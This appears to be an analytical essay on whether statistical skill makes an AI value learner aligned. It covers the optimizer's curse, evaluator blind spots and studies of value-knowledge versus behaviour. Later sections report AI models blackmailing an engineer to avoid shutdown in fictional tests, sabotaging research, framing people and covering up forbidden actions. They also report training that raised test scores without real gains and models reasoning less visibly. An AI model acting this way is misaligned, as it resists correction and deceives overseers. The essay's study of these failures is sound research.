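Scientists have no single model they can use for everything. Chemistry follows from quantum physics in principle, but the calculations are usually too long, so chemists use coarser models, and biologists and economists use coarser ones still. Dearnaley points out that each model is useful only within limits, which scientists may know only roughly. If an AI designed a high-pressure tank using a gas law that holds only at low pressure, the tank might burst. A model of what people like has limits too. It may be reliable about a week's holiday but worthless about a lifespan of 500 years. An AI that routinely checks whether its gas laws apply should also check whether its model of what people like applies.

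Outside those limits, Dearnaley expects a mistaken plan to do about as well as a random one. Random guessing on a test with five answers per question scores about 20%, which helps only someone who would otherwise score lower. People have spent centuries arranging their cities to suit themselves, so a random change to a city will usually make it worse. He therefore expects a value learner to avoid situations that nobody has experienced.

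Changes in basic concepts are harder to handle. Doctors once took a stopped heart as the sign of death. Then they learned to keep a heart beating in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working, and the old concept no longer gave a clear answer. Physiologists could describe what was happening in the patient's body, but whether the patient was dead depended partly on what people valued about being alive. An AI that was good at science would notice that the old concept no longer worked, but it would still need a way to choose a new one. It couldn't choose a definition of death by finding which one best predicts experiments, as chemists can with their concepts.

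### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an AI compares 40 equally good plans. Its estimate of each plan's value has an independent error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the plan with the highest estimate is the one the AI overestimates most, by about 2.2 on average. This average overestimate grows as the AI compares more plans.

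| Equally good plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 200,000 | 4.5 |

Dearnaley's figure of five standard deviations is too high for 200,000 plans. The chance that any of them is overrated by that much is only about 6%. The AI would have to compare about 3.5 million plans for one such error to occur on average.

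Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. When the options' true values differ, the option with the highest estimate is more often the best one, so the average overestimate is smaller. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 because a mistake in their simulation had made the average overestimate shrink too fast as the differences grew. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 reported in the original paper.

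Dearnaley's remedy is to judge each plan by a cautious lower bound. The AI subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each estimate, and the multiple rises with the number of plans, from two for 40 plans to about four and a half for 200,000. This penalises the plans the AI understands least. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, they all fall by the same amount and their order doesn't change.

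Smith and Winkler instead propose using Bayes's rule. The AI treats each estimate as evidence and combines it with a prior about how good such plans usually are. With bell curves throughout, this gives

corrected estimate = m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where m is the average true value of plans of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true values and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The noisier the estimate, the closer it moves to the average.

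A town's AI is considering plans for an old bridge, and it can make both corrections. The true values of such plans average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plan | Estimate | σ | Lower bound, 40 plans | Lower bound, 200,000 plans | Bayesian correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the bridge | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.2 |
| Build a new bridge | 2.8 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.7 | 1.4 |
| Move all traffic underground | 3.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −5.5 | 0.7 |

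Without a correction, the AI would put the traffic underground. The Bayesian correction favours a new bridge no matter how many other plans the AI has looked at. The lower bound favours a new bridge if the AI looked at 40 plans, but repairs if it looked at 200,000, even though it has learned nothing new about either bridge. Dearnaley reduces this effect by counting only the plans close enough to the leading plan to have won by luck.

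If its prior and error sizes are right, the Bayesian method eliminates the average disappointment, whereas the lower bound often makes a good plan look worse than it is. That may be worth accepting when a mistake would be a disaster. Unlike the lower bound, the Bayesian method also requires the AI to know how much the plans' true values vary, but the AI may be able to work this out from the estimates. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.41 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the true values must also have a standard deviation of 1, because the variances add. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes Smith and Winkler's approach as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this kind of inference.

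All this supports Dearnaley's point that the optimizer's curse is well understood and that scientists already correct for it. Particle physicists who search many energies for a new particle routinely allow for the number of places they have looked. A value learner with the same knowledge of statistics could apply this correction to its plans for people. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and an AI could know this for its predictions about bridges without knowing it for its estimates of human values.

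### How an error comes to light

Suppose an AI chooses the alloy it estimates to be strongest out of 40, and believes the errors in its estimates are half their real size. If the alloys' true strengths and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen alloy's estimated strength averages about 3.1. The AI corrects this to 2.4, but when engineers test the alloy, its strength averages only 1.5. After ten such choices, the average shortfall would be about four times as large as chance would usually produce. The AI would then have good reason to revise its belief about the size of its errors, and its next predictions would be better.

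Now suppose the AI makes the same mistake about plans for people and asks them to rate its favourite. If they overrate the plan for the same reasons as the AI did, their ratings will average about 2.4, and the AI will conclude that the error size it assumed was right. The evaluator who couldn't see the hidden error messages would give such false confirmation. An experiment can expose a false theory of nature whatever anyone thinks of the theory, but exposing a false theory of value requires somebody to judge the results correctly.

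Time can improve those judgements. People may like a proposed plan but hate living with it, so an AI that ran a small trial for a year would find many of its mistakes. But trials can't correct errors that people never notice, or errors that change people's standards during the trial. Some errors would remain after any amount of observation, because different values can produce the same behaviour.

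The optimizer's curse also wouldn't ruin the AI's science where tests are cheap and reliable. An engineer can make the ten alloys that look best, test them all and keep the strongest, so overestimating their strength only wastes a few samples. An AI might therefore become very good at engineering without learning to distrust its highest estimate, and then trust that estimate when making plans for people too.

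AI is already good at alignment research that has a reliable test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a model for about half an hour. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

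Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could use a benchmark to check whether a fix worked. They contrast this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where a flawed human judge can miss errors. Whoever built the benchmark still had to decide what counted as deception. The agents were very good at reaching the target, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the agents would notice if the target was wrong.

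*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the stronger claim that people who grade an AI's answers may not know what aligned behaviour looks like, even in familiar situations. An AI with the right values might tell its graders things they didn't want to hear, and they would mark it down. If so, training would select for the wrong thing from the beginning. The essay argues for this but doesn't measure how often it happens.

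### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

A value learner that is 95% sure Tom wants to quit smoking will try to help him. A tobacco company's AI that is equally sure could use that knowledge to send him a discount on the day he is most likely to give in. The two systems have the same posterior but different goals, and better inference would make both more effective. Dearnaley's argument covers only the first kind of system, because skill at inference can't give a system the aim of helping people.

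In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley describes a case of this from his own life, though he uses it to make a different point. He has understood since his teens that evolution shaped his desires because they tended to produce descendants, but this hasn't made him try to have as many descendants as possible. He is happily married with a child, and describes himself as "only weakly aligned" to evolutionary fitness itself. Dearnaley finds this encouraging because it suggests that a motive can persist in a mind that fully understands the motive's origin. It is less encouraging if an AI's motives only roughly match what its makers wanted, because those motives could persist too.

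Experiments on today's chatbots can show how far a model's knowledge of values determines its behavior, but not what a value learner in Dearnaley's sense would do, because developers don't build these chatbots as value learners.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested this with 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each one, language models wrote possible actions that expressed different values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. When asked to pick the action that best expressed a named value, four models were right about 89% of the time. Two human experts scored 91% on a sample. The models did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held the value. The largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement.

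Huang and colleagues also gave ten models a standard questionnaire about their own values and compared the answers with the actions they chose when nobody had named a value. The correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.41 for the 47 people who took the same tests, so people's accounts of their values don't predict their choices much better. The questionnaire itself may cause part of the gap between answers and actions. The models' average answers agreed closely with the average person's on the questionnaire (0.91) and even more closely on the choices of action (0.99), which suggests that the two tests measure different things in both people and models.

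In the experiment, all ten models had almost identical priorities in their choices, while the correlation between pairs of people's priorities ranged from 0.98 down to −0.79. A model that acts on the average person's priorities will serve some people badly, even if it can describe what each of them wants.

More reasoning doesn't always bring a model's advice closer to the values it says it would encourage. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, showed models a set of dilemmas and asked which of ten values they would encourage in each. The models then wrote advice, either at once or after four steps of reasoning. On a scale where 1 means the advice fully matches the stated values, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered at once and 0.42 when it reasoned first. Random choices scored about 0.30. Reasoning also lowered the scores of two small open models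 but raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four.

The measure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because good advice may address only two or three values and is counted as neutral on the rest. Still, the result contrasts with the tests of probabilistic reasoning, where time to think brought models much closer to Bayes's rule. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement or power in its reasoning but then left it out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues got more reliable improvements by correcting the final advice than by correcting the reasoning, so better reasoning about values did not automatically improve the advice.

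### How far alignment training carries over

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. Pachocki argues that smarter machines will work with more abstract concepts and in situations less and less like their training, where the values they were taught may not carry over. This resembles the error of trusting a model outside its range, but here the problem affects what the AI does, and it can happen even if the AI correctly understands what people want.

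In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), quotes a typical piece of reasoning in which the model acknowledges that its plan could count as blackmail but decides that the stakes are high enough to go ahead. The model had recognised the ethical problem, so a better understanding of what people object to would not have been enough to stop it.

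Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across fictional tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in situations like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
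| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice was very different from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. Yet training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests. It also gave the best results in a separate audit of the model's behaviour. Training on situations like the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in the audit, so developers could have thought the model was safer than it was.

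The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports a similar benefit from *Model Spec Midtraining*, which teaches a model its written specification before training it to behave accordingly.

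These results support optimists by showing that a model can learn to apply its ethical understanding to its own conduct, and that a small amount of the right training may be enough. But the model didn't make this connection by itself, even though it could already give good advice. The connection was also incomplete after training, when the model knew a lot about Claude's character but didn't fully treat that character as its own. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and when asked what it believed itself.

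Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on older models of small and medium size, and acknowledge that their methods may not work as well on more capable ones. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious training methods generalized poorly. They had to search for one that generalized well, and could tell that it did only because they had kept some tests out of the training.

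Current models behave well most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote that most large language models of late 2025 were "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about later ones. A year later, Lindsey listed cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

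AI had made major discoveries in mathematics by then, so ability in science doesn't guarantee good conduct. Dearnaley was writing about value learners, so this doesn't directly contradict him. A chatbot that blackmails an engineer may know exactly what people would think of the blackmail, in which case the statistical skills he describes wouldn't help. The failures do count against his starting assumption, because they show how hard it is to give an AI an aim of serving people that lasts when its work is very different from its training.

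An AI's aims are also becoming harder to discover. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to read when they want to know why it acted.
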